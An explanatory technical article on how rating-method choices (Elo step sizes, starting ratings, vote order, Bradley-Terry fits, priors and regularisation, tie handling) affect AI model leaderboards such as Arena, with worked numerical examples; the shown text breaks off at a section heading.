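# How starting values, priors, tie rules and aggregation methods change AI model rankings

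## How votes and test scores become a ranking

A ranking of AI models lists them in order of strength, usually with a number beside each name. Developers cite rankings when they release a system, and customers use them to choose between systems they have no time to test. The numbers come from a rating method, which is a statistical procedure for turning raw results into a single order. Every rating method has settings that someone has to choose, such as the rating a new model starts with or how much a tie counts. Some settings change only the numbers, while others also affect which of two models ranks higher.

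### Battles and test tables

Most rankings start from one of two kinds of data. The first is the battle, in which two models answer the same prompt and a person or an AI judge votes for one answer or declares a tie. The best-known public source of battles is Arena, a website that opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena. A visitor types any prompt, reads two answers side by side without knowing which models wrote them, and votes. The site shows the models' names only after the vote. In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain that the site asks users to compare answers rather than score them out of ten because a large crowd will not share a grading scale, but each user can pick the better of two answers.

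On 22 November 2026, the text ranking from Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. That many models form 90,951 possible pairs, with an average of about 100 votes per pair. Many pairs have no votes, because a model that left the site in 2023 was never compared with one released in 2026. The rating method has to place such models on one scale through the opponents that connect them.

The second kind of raw material is a table with a row for each test and a column for each model. These tables usually have holes. The research group Epoch AI tracks 248 models, and its page on one of them, Epoch AI's *Mixtral 8x7B*, sets that model beside three others of the same year. Three of the tests look like this:

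| | Mixtral 8x7B | Mistral AI, Sept. 2023 | OpenAI, March 2023 | Anthropic, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DTBench (conceptual reasoning) | 50% | none | none | 52% |
| Adversarial NLI (language) | 55% | 47% | none | none |
| HellaSwag (language) | 87% | 81% | 95% | none |
| Epoch AI's overall index | 113 | 103 | 122 | 117 |

A plain average of the available scores gives the OpenAI model 95%, both Mistral AI models 64% and the Anthropic model 52%. The Anthropic model comes last because its only score is from a hard test, even though it beat Mixtral on that test. Epoch AI's index places it second of the four.

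Test scores can also be turned into battles. *WB ELO* describes a rating for the test set WildBench that compares two models' scores on each of 1,024 prompts. The higher-scoring model wins a virtual battle if the scores differ by at least 3 points, and smaller differences count as ties. Fifty models yield about 1.25 million virtual battles with no new votes.

### From a rating gap to a win chance

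A rating is a number for a model's strength, and it has a meaning only through the battles it predicts. If model A has rating $R_A$ and model B has rating $R_B$, the chance that A wins is

$$p_{AB} = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

The curve is the logistic function, and the constants 10 and 400 come from chess. When two models have equal ratings, the exponent is zero and each has a 50% chance of winning. Boubdir, Kim and colleagues (2023) explain in *Elo Uncovered* that a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance of winning. A 100-point lead means a 64% chance.

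Small gaps in score mean very little. In November 2026, Claude Fable 5 stood sixth on Arena's text ranking with 1,504 points and Claude Fable 5.2 stood eighth with 1,502. Under the rating formula, a 2-point lead gives a win chance of 50.3%. The leader, Gemini 4 Carbon, was 7 points ahead of the runner-up (51.0%) and 34 ahead of the model in fifteenth place (54.9%). A user who tried the first and fifteenth models on a handful of prompts would struggle to tell which was which. Where a rating method counts a tie as half a win, these percentages are expected scores, not chances of an outright win.

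### Two ways to find the ratings

The formula predicts results from ratings, but a rating method has to do the reverse. Two methods are the most common. The Elo method processes the battles one at a time. After each battle, it moves points from the loser to the winner, with more points moved when the result is more surprising, up to a maximum called the step size or K-factor.

The Bradley-Terry method takes all the battles at once. Write $w_{ij}$ for the number of battles that model $i$ won against model $j$. For any proposed set of ratings, the probability of seeing exactly the results that occurred is

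$$L(R) = \prod_{i \neq j} p_{ij}^{\,w_{ij}}$$

This is the likelihood, and the Bradley-Terry ratings are the ones that maximise it. In practice the software maximises its logarithm, $\sum w_{ij} \log p_{ij}$, which peaks at the same ratings. Chiang and colleagues describe the task as minimising a cross-entropy loss, which is the same sum with its sign reversed and a weight on each battle.

If model A wins 64 of 100 battles against model B, the likelihood peaks where $p_{AB}$ equals 0.64, and the formula converts that to a gap of $400 \log_{10}(64/36)$, almost exactly 100 points. If a third model, C, loses to B by the same 64 to 36 and has never met A, the fit places C another 100 points below B and predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time. This prediction relies on the assumption that one number per model is enough to predict the results between any two models.

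Suppose A and C then do meet, and split 100 battles evenly. No three ratings can reproduce all three results, and the fit has to compromise: it places B about 33 points below A, and C about 33 below B. A now has a predicted win chance of 55% against B, whom it actually beat 64% of the time. What the fit does preserve is each model's total. Setting the slope of the log-likelihood to zero gives, for every model $i$,

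$$\sum_j w_{ij} = \sum_j n_{ij}\, p_{ij}$$

where $n_{ij}$ is the number of battles between $i$ and $j$. Each model's predicted wins, added up over all its opponents, equal its real ones. A model's rating therefore depends on whom it met as well as how often it won.

The likelihood depends only on differences between ratings, $R_B - R_A$, so adding 500 to every rating changes neither the win probabilities nor the likelihood. The software has to set the centre of the scale, because the data fit a centre of 1000 and a centre of 1500 equally well. Chiang and colleagues fix the first model's coefficient at zero. The Arena notebook described in *Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) multiplies each fitted coefficient by 400 and adds 1000. Neither step can change the order of the models.

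One exception matters for small projects. If the pool splits into two groups with no battles between them, adding a constant to the ratings in only one group also leaves the likelihood unchanged. The votes then contain no information about which group is stronger, so the software's settings determine how it ranks models in one group against models in the other.

Even in a well-connected pool, ratings vary slightly between runs of the software. In 2024, eduagarcia noted in *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook* that the published Arena ratings differed slightly from those from the public code. A reply confirmed that the data and settings were identical and attributed the difference to numerical error in the fit.

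### How Arena changed its method

Arena has used both methods. It began as an academic project of a group named LMSYS, whose launch post, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), gave Elo ratings for nine models from about 4,700 votes. The group wanted a method that could rate many models without votes on every pair, place a new model after few battles, and produce a single order. Elo looked promising on all three counts, but the ratings fluctuated a lot. LMSYS tried to tune the step size, then began shuffling the votes into 1,000 different orders and rating the models on each.

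In December 2023, LMSYS switched to the Bradley-Terry method. Its December *Chatbot Arena* update (2023) justified the change by two differences between chatbots and chess players. Chess needs a method that works as games come in from around the world, whereas Arena has every vote in one place. Chess players also improve, whereas a released model mostly stays the same, so the order of its votes should not matter. But companies sometimes replace the model behind a product name, and LMSYS had been pooling the votes for two versions of GPT-4. It therefore had to separate them, and the March version scored 1201 and the June version 1152.

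LMSYS reported that the two methods produced very similar average ratings and nearly identical rankings. The new method made the ratings more stable and narrowed their confidence intervals (the range around a rating that reflects the limited number of battles), which had been too wide.

Arena's *FAQ* still names Bradley-Terry as its method, but Arena has changed which votes it counts and how it weights them, and has added other kinds of ranking. The project became a company, LMArena, which published its ranking code and shortened its name to Arena in January 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records that since July 2025 the fit has given more weight to battles between models that appear rarely. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from ordinary chats that the site converts into battles. Those votes favoured the answer on the left and models from the company whose model had answered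 earlier in the chat, so Arena added a term to the fit for each bias. Since June it has ranked AI agents on signals such as retries and users' disapproval. In July, according to Arena's *Product Changelog* (2026), it introduced rankings by reward models, which are AI systems that predict human preferences from earlier votes.

All nine models from the launch post are still in the pool. Vicuna 13B, the first leader, stood 393rd in November 2026, and the other eight were between 415th and 427th. The only change in their order since 2023 was that Alpaca 13B had overtaken OpenAssistant's Pythia model, which had led it by 57 points. The later list has different voters, far more votes and a new rating method, so the reversal can't be traced to any one cause. The other models kept their order despite these changes, which is some reassurance that large gaps are reliable, but less reassurance about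 the small gaps at the top of the current list.

### Arbitrary choices, and which of them matter

A choice is arbitrary if neither the data nor the stated purpose of the ranking settles it. LMSYS's change of method was not arbitrary. If the purpose is to rank fixed systems on all the votes collected so far, the result should not depend on the order of the votes. Arena's September 2026 rewrite of the steerability score in its agent ranking was not arbitrary either, because measuring how well an agent follows its user required it. The old score measured how often a model fixed a mistake right after the user's correction, so a model that made more mistakes had more chances to pass, and one that was right the first time earned nothing.

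It is harder to decide how much a tie should count. Arena's voters have had one button for a tie and another for two bad answers, and the December 2023 method counted a tie as half a win and half a loss. Collecting more votes would not settle whether two bad answers deserve the same half point as two good ones, and neither does a purpose like "find the best chatbot". Someone has to make that judgment, and competent people could disagree about it.

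Many arbitrary choices change the scores but not the order of the models. Adding a constant to every rating leaves the gaps unchanged, and replacing 400 with 800 in the win-chance formula doubles every gap. These choices do mislead people who compare scores from different lists, though. In the sample output of *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published code, Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points on data from July 2025. The leader in November 2026 had 1,527. The 403-point gap would imply odds of about ten to one between the two models, but it is meaningless unless both calculations fixed the scale at the same point.

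Choices that move some models relative to others matter most because they can cause a rank flip, a change in which of two models ranks higher. Arena publishes its text ranking both with and without tied votes. In two such lists from late 2026, the leader scored 1526 points with ties included and 1550 with ties left out. Most of the increase was shared, since every score that can be matched between the two top tens rose by 17 to 25 points. But the increases were unequal, and although the first eight places appear to have stayed the same, an Anthropic model from outside the top ten moved up to ninth, past a Google model.

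Whether models swap places depends on how close their scores are. On Arena's November list, the models ranked fifth to tenth were within 6 points of each other, so a setting that shifts one of them by 6 points relative to the others can move it from one end of the group to the other.

The scale of the ratings doesn't affect a ranking by rating alone, but it can change the ranking when ratings are combined with another score. Suppose one model has a rating of 1500 and a test score of 60, and a second has a rating of 1480 and a test score of 70. If the two numbers are added, the first model wins by 1560 to 1550. If both ratings are divided by ten before adding, the second wins by 218 to 210.

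Between the raw results and the published list, choices arise at these steps:

1. Under the Elo method, someone sets the starting ratings, the step size and the order of the votes. Boubdir and colleagues started every model at 1400. *WB ELO* starts a model at its Arena rating if it has one and at 1000 if it does not, which gives some models a lead before the first battle.
2. When the Bradley-Terry method fits all votes together, a model that has won every one of its battles has no finite best rating. A prior, an assumption about ratings made before seeing the data, or a penalty on extreme ratings brings it back to a finite number, and someone has to choose how strong that pull is.
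3. Ties need a rule. They can count as half a win, drop out, or have a probability of their own.
4. Someone decides which votes count and how much each one weighs. In July 2025 Arena reported that its filter for repeated prompts removed around 10% of all votes.
5. With a table of tests, the builder picks the tests, puts their scores on a common scale, deals with the empty cells and chooses an average.
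6. A safety ranking needs a decision about which failures to count and how bad each is. Arena's Alignment Index, launched in October 2026, combines unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion.
7. The publisher decides how much doubt to show. Arena now gives each model a unique rank and prints beside it a rank spread, the range from best to worst rank that the confidence intervals allow.

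## Starting ratings, step size and the order of votes

After a battle between models A and B, the Elo method sets A's new rating to

$$R_A' = R_A + K\,(S_A - p_{AB})$$

where $p_{AB}$ is the win chance that the old ratings implied, $S_A$ is 1 if A won and 0 if it lost, and $K$ is the step size. (Most versions give each side 0.5 for a tie.) B's rating moves by the same number of points in the other direction.

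Suppose models A and B both start at 1000, the step size is 32, and each beats the other once. A wins first. Its predicted chance of winning was 50%, so it gains 16 points, which puts A at 1016 and B at 984. B then wins with a predicted chance of 45.4%, so it gains 17.5 points and finishes at 1001.5, while A drops to 998.5. If the votes arrive in the opposite order, A finishes ahead. The Bradley-Terry method would rate the models equal in either case, because each has one win. A smaller step size narrows the gap but does not close it. With a step size of 4, the last winner leads by about 0.05 points.

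Longer streaks distort the ratings more. If A wins 50 battles in a row and B wins the next 50, B ends up roughly 65 points ahead with a step size of 4, the default in the Arena notebook code that bryanyzhu reproduces. The notebook also processes the votes in reverse order, and bryanyzhu reports that this changed the models' ratings substantially.

### How long a wrong start lasts

If every model starts at the same rating, its value doesn't affect the order, because the update uses only the differences between ratings. A starting rating that is wrong relative to the others can distort the order.

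Take a model whose rating is $d$ points too high, and let it fight opponents of equal true strength whose ratings stay fixed. It wins half its battles. For small gaps, the formula predicts that it should win a share of about $0.5 + 0.00144\,d$, so it loses $0.00144\,K d$ points per battle on average. After $n$ battles the remaining error is about

$$d_n \approx d_0\, e^{-nK/695}$$

The error shrinks by a factor of $e$ (to 37% of its size) in 174 battles at step size 4 and in 22 battles at step size 32. A tenfold reduction takes $1600/K$ battles. Szczecinski (2026), in *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians*, gives the same time constant and a rule of thumb that the effect of the starting ratings has worn off after two or three time constants, or 350 to 520 battles at step size 4. In six years of the FIFA men's football ranking, which uses the Elo method, he found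 that the ratings of the vast majority of national teams had not converged.

This matters most for a model that joins late. Suppose the established models have ratings around 1300, and a newcomer of the same strength starts at 1000. It needs about 610 battles to come within 10 points of its proper rating at step size 4, and about 76 at step size 32. Until then it ranks too low only because of its starting rating. The points it gains also come from its opponents. At step size 32, an equally strong opponent loses 11 points per battle on average while the newcomer is still near 1000. Two established models of equal strength can therefore swap places if one of them meets the newcomer early.

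With enough battles, errors in the starting ratings disappear. *WB ELO* starts models that have an Arena rating above the rest, but it uses 1.25 million virtual battles, about 50,000 per model, and at a step size of 4 any head start would vanish within each model's first few thousand. In a project with 100 battles per model and the same step size, more than half of the starting error would remain at the end.

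### What a larger step costs

A large step size $K$ corrects a wrong starting rating quickly, but it also moves the rating further after every lucky win. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (Cortez and Tossounian, 2024) proves that with random pairings and a fixed step size, the ratings keep fluctuating and only the distribution of those fluctuations settles. As $K$ falls, the ratings approach the true strengths at a rate of $\sqrt{K}$, so halving the typical error requires a step size one quarter as large.

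Szczecinski's approximation for the variance of a settled rating is $173.7\,K/2$. If the errors of two models are independent, the typical error in the gap between them is $\sqrt{173.7\,K}$, and a gap of that size gives 84% confidence that the higher-rated model is really stronger. For common step sizes the formulas give:

| Step size | Battles until a small starting error falls to a tenth | Typical error of one rating | Gap needed for 84% confidence |
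|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,600 | 9 points | 13 points |
| 4 | 400 | 19 points | 26 points |
| 16 | 100 | 37 points | 53 points |
| 32 | 50 | 53 points | 75 points |

These errors are large compared with the 7-point lead at the top of Arena's November 2026 list. If Arena had still been using Elo with a single pass through the votes and a step size of 4, that lead would have given only about 60% confidence that the leader was stronger than the second-place model.

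More votes would not have helped, because a battle's influence fades as newer ones arrive. *CoArena* (Kovuru and Jannu, 2026), which describes an arena for AI agents that operate a computer, gives a formula for how precisely a single fit can measure the gap between two models that play only each other. At best, the 95% margin is $681/\sqrt{n}$ points after $n$ battles, or 22 points after 1,000. Together with Szczecinski's formula, this implies that a gap from the Elo method at step size 32 is about as uncertain as one from a fit to 22 battles, even if the two models have fought 100,000.

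### The simulations in *Elo Uncovered*

Boubdir and colleagues used simulated votes to test how vote order affects ratings. They generated 1,000 battles between two models, deciding each with a biased coin, then shuffled the results into as many as 10,000 different orders. Both models started at 1400 in every order. The ratings were stable when the better model won at least 60% of battles. When it won 51% or 55%, the two ratings repeatedly crossed as votes were counted in a single order. Averaging the ratings over 100 or more orders made them stable, and at 55% the better model's average stayed ahead.

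They repeated the test with step sizes of 1, 8, 16, 32 and 64, and found that large steps made the results from a single order of votes much less reliable for close models. If one model has a 55% chance of beating another, the true gap between them is 35 points. The variance formula suggests that the typical error in that gap is 75 points at step size 32, so the weaker model should be ahead after the last battle about a third of the time. At step size 1, that should happen less than 1% of the time.

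Human votes showed the same pattern. In the 2023 version of the study, Boubdir and colleagues used human judgments on 400 prompts. Flan-t5-xxl won 64% of its battles against the smaller Flan-t5-xl and ranked above it under all settings. Two Dolly models had a 51 to 49 record, and their order was volatile in a single pass through the votes. The 2024 version used Chatbot Arena votes, excluding ties, for pairs with at least 300 decisive battles. Claude 1 beat Claude 2.1 by 59 to 41 and kept its lead throughout. The March and June versions of GPT-4 split their votes 51 to 49, and which one ranked higher depended on the step size and the number of vote orders.

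The study also reports failures of transitivity, the property that if A is stronger than B and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C. Here the interpretation needs some care. A list of ratings is always transitive, since it is a list of numbers. What the simulations actually show is ratings in a different order from the one built into the coin flips. A fought B and B fought C, but A never met C. Two of the four cases had one large gap and one small one, with these results in points:

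| Case and gap | True gap | Step 1, mean of 100 orders | Step 16, one order | Step 16, mean of 100 orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A far above B: A minus B | 191 | 153 | 130 | 185 |
| A far above B: B minus C | 7 | −19 | 67 | 8 |
| B far above C: A minus B | 7 | −20 | −41 | 7 |
| B far above C: B minus C | 191 | 142 | 202 | 166 |

At step size 1, averaging over 100 orders still left the close pair in the wrong order in both cases. Boubdir and colleagues suggest that such small updates may be too slow, and a calculation supports this. In the first case, B loses three quarters of its battles with A and drops quickly from 1400. C meets only B, so its rating falls later, following B's. Applying the update rule to the average results, with 1,000 battles per pair, gives ratings of about 1500 for A, 1343 for B and 1358 for C, close to the published averages of 1496, 1343 and 1361. On the same calculation,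 B would not overtake C until roughly 1,900 battles per pair. Shuffling can't fix this, because every model starts at 1400 in all 100 orders. The starting rating causes the error, so these two cases are not evidence that the models' strengths do not form an order.

The study recommends averaging over at least 100 vote orders, with a small step size for closely matched models and a larger one where the difference is clear. The advice to use a small step size should also specify how many battles are needed. To resolve a 7-point gap with 84% confidence in a single pass, the step size has to be below about 0.3, and three time constants at that step size are about 7,400 battles per model. With 1,000 battles, no step size reliably ranks such a pair in one pass. Averaging over vote orders with a step size of 16 recovered all four simulated rankings, but a real set of 1,000 votes can easily favour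 the weaker of two such close models by chance.

### Replacing the updates with one fit

*am-ELO* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines how the log-likelihood of the votes changes with one model's rating. The slope is proportional to the sum, over that model's battles, of the result minus the predicted win chance. Each term in the sum has the same form as an Elo update. Elo therefore uses the same likelihood as the Bradley-Terry method, but it adjusts the ratings after each vote, based on that vote alone, and stops after the last one. Liu and colleagues propose using all the votes at every step and continuing until the likelihood reaches its maximum. They call this m-ELO, but it is the Bradley-Terry method under another name. With one model's rating held fixed and enough votes, the likelihood has a single maximum, so neither the order of the votes nor the starting ratings affect the answer.

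Their larger change is to rate the voters as well. In am-ELO the chance that voter $k$ prefers model $i$ to model $j$ is

$$p_{ij,k} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta_k (R_i - R_j)}}$$

A high $\theta_k$ means voter $k$ reliably picks the higher-rated model. At zero, the voter's choices are unrelated to the ratings, and below zero, the voter tends to pick the lower-rated model. The fit estimates every $R$ and $\theta$ together, which gives erratic voters less influence.

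Starting values matter here too, because the likelihood stays the same if every voter's $\theta$ changes sign and the ratings are all reversed. When Liu and colleagues ran the fit from five random starting points without any constraint, agreement between the five rankings settled at 0.4. This is what we would expect if two runs produced one order and three produced its exact reverse, because 4 of the 10 pairs of runs would then agree. The researchers removed the ambiguity by requiring the $\theta$ values to add up to 1, which amounts to assuming that most voters are sensible.

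The team tested the methods on Chatbot Arena votes from April to June 2023. Because the fit needs many votes from each person, they kept only the 42 voters with at least 50 votes, which left 4,321 of 33,000 votes. m-ELO and Elo averaged over 1,000 vote orders gave almost the same results. The area under the curve, which measures how well the ratings separate wins from losses (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), was 0.750 for m-ELO, 0.749 for averaged Elo and 0.758 for am-ELO. The improvement from am-ELO is small given the reported spread of about 0.007.

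The methods disagreed about two close models. Averaged Elo ranked Koala-13B above Vicuna-7B, while both fits ranked Vicuna higher. Liu and colleagues argue that Vicuna is stronger because it lost fewer battles to the models ranked above the pair, and that Elo overrated Koala for beating weak opponents. But Vicuna also fought fewer battles. It won 24% of its battles against the stronger group and 61% against the weaker group, while Koala won 18% and 71%. Koala won their direct battles 10 to 9. These votes do not clearly favour either model, so the disagreement is poor evidence that one method is more accurate.

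am-ELO's best-known stability result concerns bad voters. The team corrupted the votes of up to nearly half the voters, by flipping results, randomising them or turning them all into ties, and measured how far the ranking moved. Turning votes into ties hardly affected any method, but under the other kinds of corruption am-ELO cut the inconsistency to 30% of the level for m-ELO and averaged Elo. m-ELO did no better than averaged Elo here, so the gain came from modelling the voters and is not evidence about the effect of vote order. am-ELO also identified the corrupted voters with about 90% accuracy. The simulation does not test whether it would treat an honest voter with unusual tastes fairly.

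### When the models change

The reason to update ratings after each battle is that old votes may no longer describe the model. If a company quietly replaces the system behind a product name with one that is 50 points weaker, the Elo method at step size 4 corrects half the error in about 120 battles. A fit to all votes averages the old system with the new one, so a long record of old votes can hide the change for months. Old votes can also become outdated when the voters or their prompts change.

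An Arena post extends both batch and online ratings to systems with several parts. The batch method, extended Bradley-Terry, gives each component a coefficient and adds the coefficients of a side's active components to get its strength. Agent Arena uses it to rate models, tools and frameworks together. The online version updates the same coefficients after each battle, and RedTeam Arena uses it to rate models, players and the phrases that players try to make models produce. According to the post, the "benefit, and drawback, of the online score is that it never converges". The online score adapts when the data change, but if there is a fixed true strength, only the batch fit will converge to it.

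Elo's ability to track changing strengths is less certain than its reputation suggests. *An Analysis of Elo Rating Systems via Markov Chains* (2024) proves convergence results for fixed strengths but leaves open whether the method can provably track changing ones. This ability matters less for ranking models that don't change.

### Choosing a remedy

Shuffling the votes and averaging the resulting ratings takes little compute. It suits a project that already uses the Elo method on fixed models and has enough battles that the starting ratings have little effect. *Understand, Solve and Translate* (2025), a study of mathematical reasoning across languages, used a step size of 4, random match orders and 1,000 bootstrap rounds.

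A bootstrap round draws a new sample from the votes, with repeats allowed, so the spread across rounds also reflects the limited number of votes. Shuffling alone leaves out this source of uncertainty, so the standard error of the average across shuffled orders falls towards zero as the number of orders grows, even if the project has only 50 votes.

Shrinking steps suit a live ranking that new models keep joining. Kovuru and Jannu start each agent at a step size of 48 and reduce it towards 12 as its battles accumulate, reaching 30 after 30 battles. By then about 20% of a small starting error remains, compared with about 60% under a constant step size of 12. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes rating methods such as Glicko and TrueSkill, which store an uncertainty with each rating. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) explains that Glicko-2 takes larger steps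 when that uncertainty is high.

Steps can also shrink too fast. *LigBench* (2026), a benchmark for research ideas written by language models, multiplies the step size by a constant factor below 1 after each update and gives a proof sketch that the scores converge to the true ones. The sketch relies on the steps having a finite sum, $K_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor. A finite sum guarantees that the scores stop moving, but it also limits how far they can move. On the chess scale, a first step of 32 and a factor of 0.9 give a sum of 320 points, and about 63% of a small starting error would never be corrected.

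When the models are fixed and all their votes are available, fitting all the votes at once is the better default because there is no step size or vote order to choose. *SocialGym* (2026), which ranks models by their play in social games, uses the Bradley-Terry method partly because it had only six episodes per pair in each game, too few for online updates to converge. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) computes Elo ratings but adds a Bradley-Terry fit because Elo ratings are sensitive to order. Corrections are also easier with a fit, because the operator can delete a fraudulent vote and fit again. Under the Elo method, that vote has already affected later updates, so the operator has to replay the sequence without it. The fit does need a penalty or prior when a model has won or lost every battle.

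A live site can use both a fit and Elo. In CoArena's design, the site publishes fitted ratings and updates them on a fixed schedule, every 30 seconds in the worked example. It shows Elo values beside them so that voters see their votes counted immediately. A new agent's fitted rating is withheld until the agent has 30 rated battles. At that point, the 95% margin is still at least 124 points either way by Kovuru and Jannu's own formula.

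## Priors and regularisation when all votes are fitted together

Fitting all battles at once removes the effect of vote order, but for some sets of votes, no finite ratings maximise the likelihood. *Regularization in Paired Comparison Models via Pseudo-Games and Phantom Players* (Glickman, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which model A beats model B in all five of their battles. If $p$ is A's chance of winning, the likelihood is $p^5$, which keeps growing until $p = 1$, and a win chance of 1 requires an infinite gap in ratings. Five wins are weak evidence for such a gap, because a model with a 331-point lead would win five in a row half the time.

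### When the votes give a finite rating

L. R. Ford proved in 1957 exactly which results give finite ratings, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) restates his condition. For every way of splitting the pool into two groups, some model in each group must have beaten some model in the other. Equivalently, if we draw an arrow from the winner to the loser of each battle, we must be able to follow arrows from any model to any other. Such a pool is called strongly connected, and its ratings are finite and unique once the software has fixed the centre of the scale.

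The condition fails if any model is unbeaten or has never won. It can also fail when every model has both wins and losses. For example, if two new models split their battles with each other and win every battle against older models, the fit puts both infinitely far ahead of the rest. If two groups of models have never met, the gap between them is undetermined. Wu, Junker and Niezink (2022), in *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models*, recommend analysing the groups separately in either case. One tie between the groups is enough to restore the condition if ties count as half a win for each side.

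A pool that meets the condition can still fail it when the votes are resampled for a bootstrap. If a model has lost only two battles, about 13.5% of the resampled sets of votes contain neither loss, and the model's rating in those sets is infinite. The upper end of its 95% confidence interval is the 97.5th percentile of its resampled ratings, so that is infinite too. A model needs about four losses for the upper end to be finite.

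Software often doesn't report the failure, and the optimiser simply stops when further steps bring little improvement and prints whatever large number it has reached. If two unbeaten models have never been compared directly, the stopping rule can determine which ranks first.

### A squared penalty is a bell-shaped prior

The usual repair is to subtract a penalty for extreme ratings. The algebra is easier in log-odds, so let $\beta_i$ be model $i$'s rating divided by 173.7, with zero at the centre of the scale. The penalised fit maximises

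$$\log L(\beta) - \lambda \sum_i \beta_i^2$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. An infinite rating would now cost infinitely much, so the best ratings are always finite. Arena gives two reasons for including such a term in its extended Bradley-Terry method: it prevents overfitting, and it makes the solution unique when there are few votes.

The same formula follows from a prior. Suppose that before seeing any votes we believe each $\beta_i$ comes from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation $s$. Its density is proportional to $e^{-\beta_i^2/2s^2}$. Bayes' rule multiplies the likelihood by these densities, and taking the logarithm gives

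$$\log L(\beta) - \frac{1}{2s^2}\sum_i \beta_i^2 + \text{constant}$$

This is the penalised fit with $\lambda = 1/(2s^2)$, so a narrow prior is a strong penalty. Someone who adds a squared penalty only to keep the software stable is also assuming something about how far apart models are likely to be.

Without a penalty, each model's predicted wins add up to its real wins. With one, setting the slope to zero gives

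$$\text{real wins} - \text{predicted wins} = \frac{\beta_i}{s^2}$$

If $s = 1$, a model rated 1.7 above the centre loses 1.7 wins, which is large over 20 battles but negligible over 1,000.

### Twenty battles against a thousand

Suppose models X and Y have both fought the same opponent, whose rating is fixed at zero. X won 18 of 20 battles and Y won 850 of 1,000. Without a prior, X's rating in log-odds is $\ln(18/2) = 2.20$ and Y's is $\ln(850/150) = 1.73$, so X leads by 80 points on the chess scale.

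With a normal prior of mean 0 and standard deviation 1, X's rating must satisfy $18 - 20p = \beta$, where $p$ is the win chance that $\beta$ implies. The solution is 1.54. For Y, the equation is $850 - 1000p = \beta$, and the solution is 1.72. Y now leads by 32 points, although the votes are the same.

X and Y swap places at the prior width where the same $\beta$ solves both equations. This requires $18 - 20p = 850 - 1000p$, so $p = 0.849$ and $\beta = 1.727$. Each model's fitted wins are then 1.02 below its actual wins, so $s^2 = 1.727/1.02$ and $s = 1.30$, or 226 rating points. X leads Y only if the prior is wider than this.

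| Prior | X | Y | Leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 382 | 301 | X |
| Normal, standard deviation 347 points | 339 | 301 | X |
| Normal, 226 points | 300 | 300 | level |
| Normal, 174 points | 267 | 299 | Y |
| Half a win and half a loss added | 348 | 301 | X |
| One win and one loss added | 321 | 300 | X |
| Two wins and two losses added | 280 | 299 | Y |

The last three rows use pseudo-results, which are invented wins and losses added to the real ones. With one added win and one added loss each, X's record becomes 19 to 3 and Y's becomes 851 to 151, and X stays ahead. With two of each, the records are 20 to 4 and 852 to 152, and Y leads. The lead switches at about 1.46 added wins and 1.46 added losses.

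*Prior Distributions for the Bradley-Terry Model of Paired Comparisons* (Whelan, 2017) shows that adding pseudo-results, with equal numbers of wins and losses against a fictitious team of fixed strength, amounts to placing a particular bell-shaped prior on each team's strength. The paper mentions adding half a win and half a loss, as an earlier rating system did, and one of each as an obvious alternative. Both settings leave X ahead here, but a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, which looks just as natural, puts Y ahead.

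Glickman calls the fictitious opponent a phantom player. He also considers adding a small number $\delta$ of wins and losses between every pair of real competitors. This pulls ratings together more strongly in larger pools, because each competitor gets pseudo-results against all the others. He approximates $\lambda$ as $\delta J/4$ for $J$ competitors. With $\delta = 0.01$, this resembles a normal prior with a standard deviation of 777 points in a pool of ten models, but only 119 points in a pool of 427. Copying $\delta$ from a small pool to a large one would therefore unintentionally tighten the prior. The phantom player adds the same number of pseudo-results per model regardless of pool size.

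### A rank flip with equal schedules

A prior can also change the order of competitors that have played the same number of games. Glickman fitted the 2025 Major League Baseball season, in which 30 teams played 2,430 games. The ordinary fit was finite, but teams played some opponents much more often than others. He compared the ordinary fit with fits that used a squared penalty, pseudo-games or a phantom player, choosing the strength of each by how well it predicted games left out of the fit.

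Milwaukee came first in every fit. Its chance of beating Colorado, the weakest team, fell from 79.7% in the ordinary fit to 70.8% with the phantom player. Glickman concludes that regularisation did not substantially change the results at the top and bottom. That is fair, but Toronto, which was second by 0.003 in the ordinary fit, fell to third in all three regularised fits, behind Philadelphia by 0.011 or 0.012.

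A likely reason is that a strong penalty gives less credit for beating hard opponents. As $s$ shrinks, all predicted win chances approach 50%, and each rating approaches $s^2$ times half the difference between wins and losses. The ranking then depends on wins minus losses, regardless of opponent. In an arena where some models get far more battles than others, a strong model would also gain simply from having more battles.

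### The centre of the prior

In the example of X and Y, the prior pulled both models towards the rating of their common opponent. If the prior is instead centred more than 123 points above that opponent, X stays ahead even when the prior's standard deviation is 174 points.

Many fits centre the prior on the pool's average, so the result depends on which models are in the pool. Fitting X, Y and their opponent as a pool of three, again with a standard deviation of 174 points, puts X 325 points above the opponent and Y 301. Adding three more weak models, each with thousands of even battles against the opponent, lowers the pool's average and strengthens the pull on X and Y. X drops to 293 points and Y to 300, so Y takes the lead even though neither model has received a new vote.

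Whelan's paper sets four conditions that help separate a prior's acceptable effects from the others: the prior should treat all teams alike, treat winning and losing symmetrically, be a proper probability distribution, and give the same results if a team that never played is left out. Independent normal priors meet all four conditions, so an entrant without battles would not affect X and Y. The three weak models affect them only because their battles locate the centre of the pool. Pseudo-games between every pair fail the last condition.

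He also considers it unfair for a rating system to use prior information that distinguishes between teams. Applied to AI models, this rule excludes some useful information. A new model from a leading developer is probably better than the average of a pool that goes back to 2023, so a prior centred on its predecessor's rating would often predict better. But that prior would also give established companies an advantage that a newcomer could not earn.

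### Anchoring on a reference model

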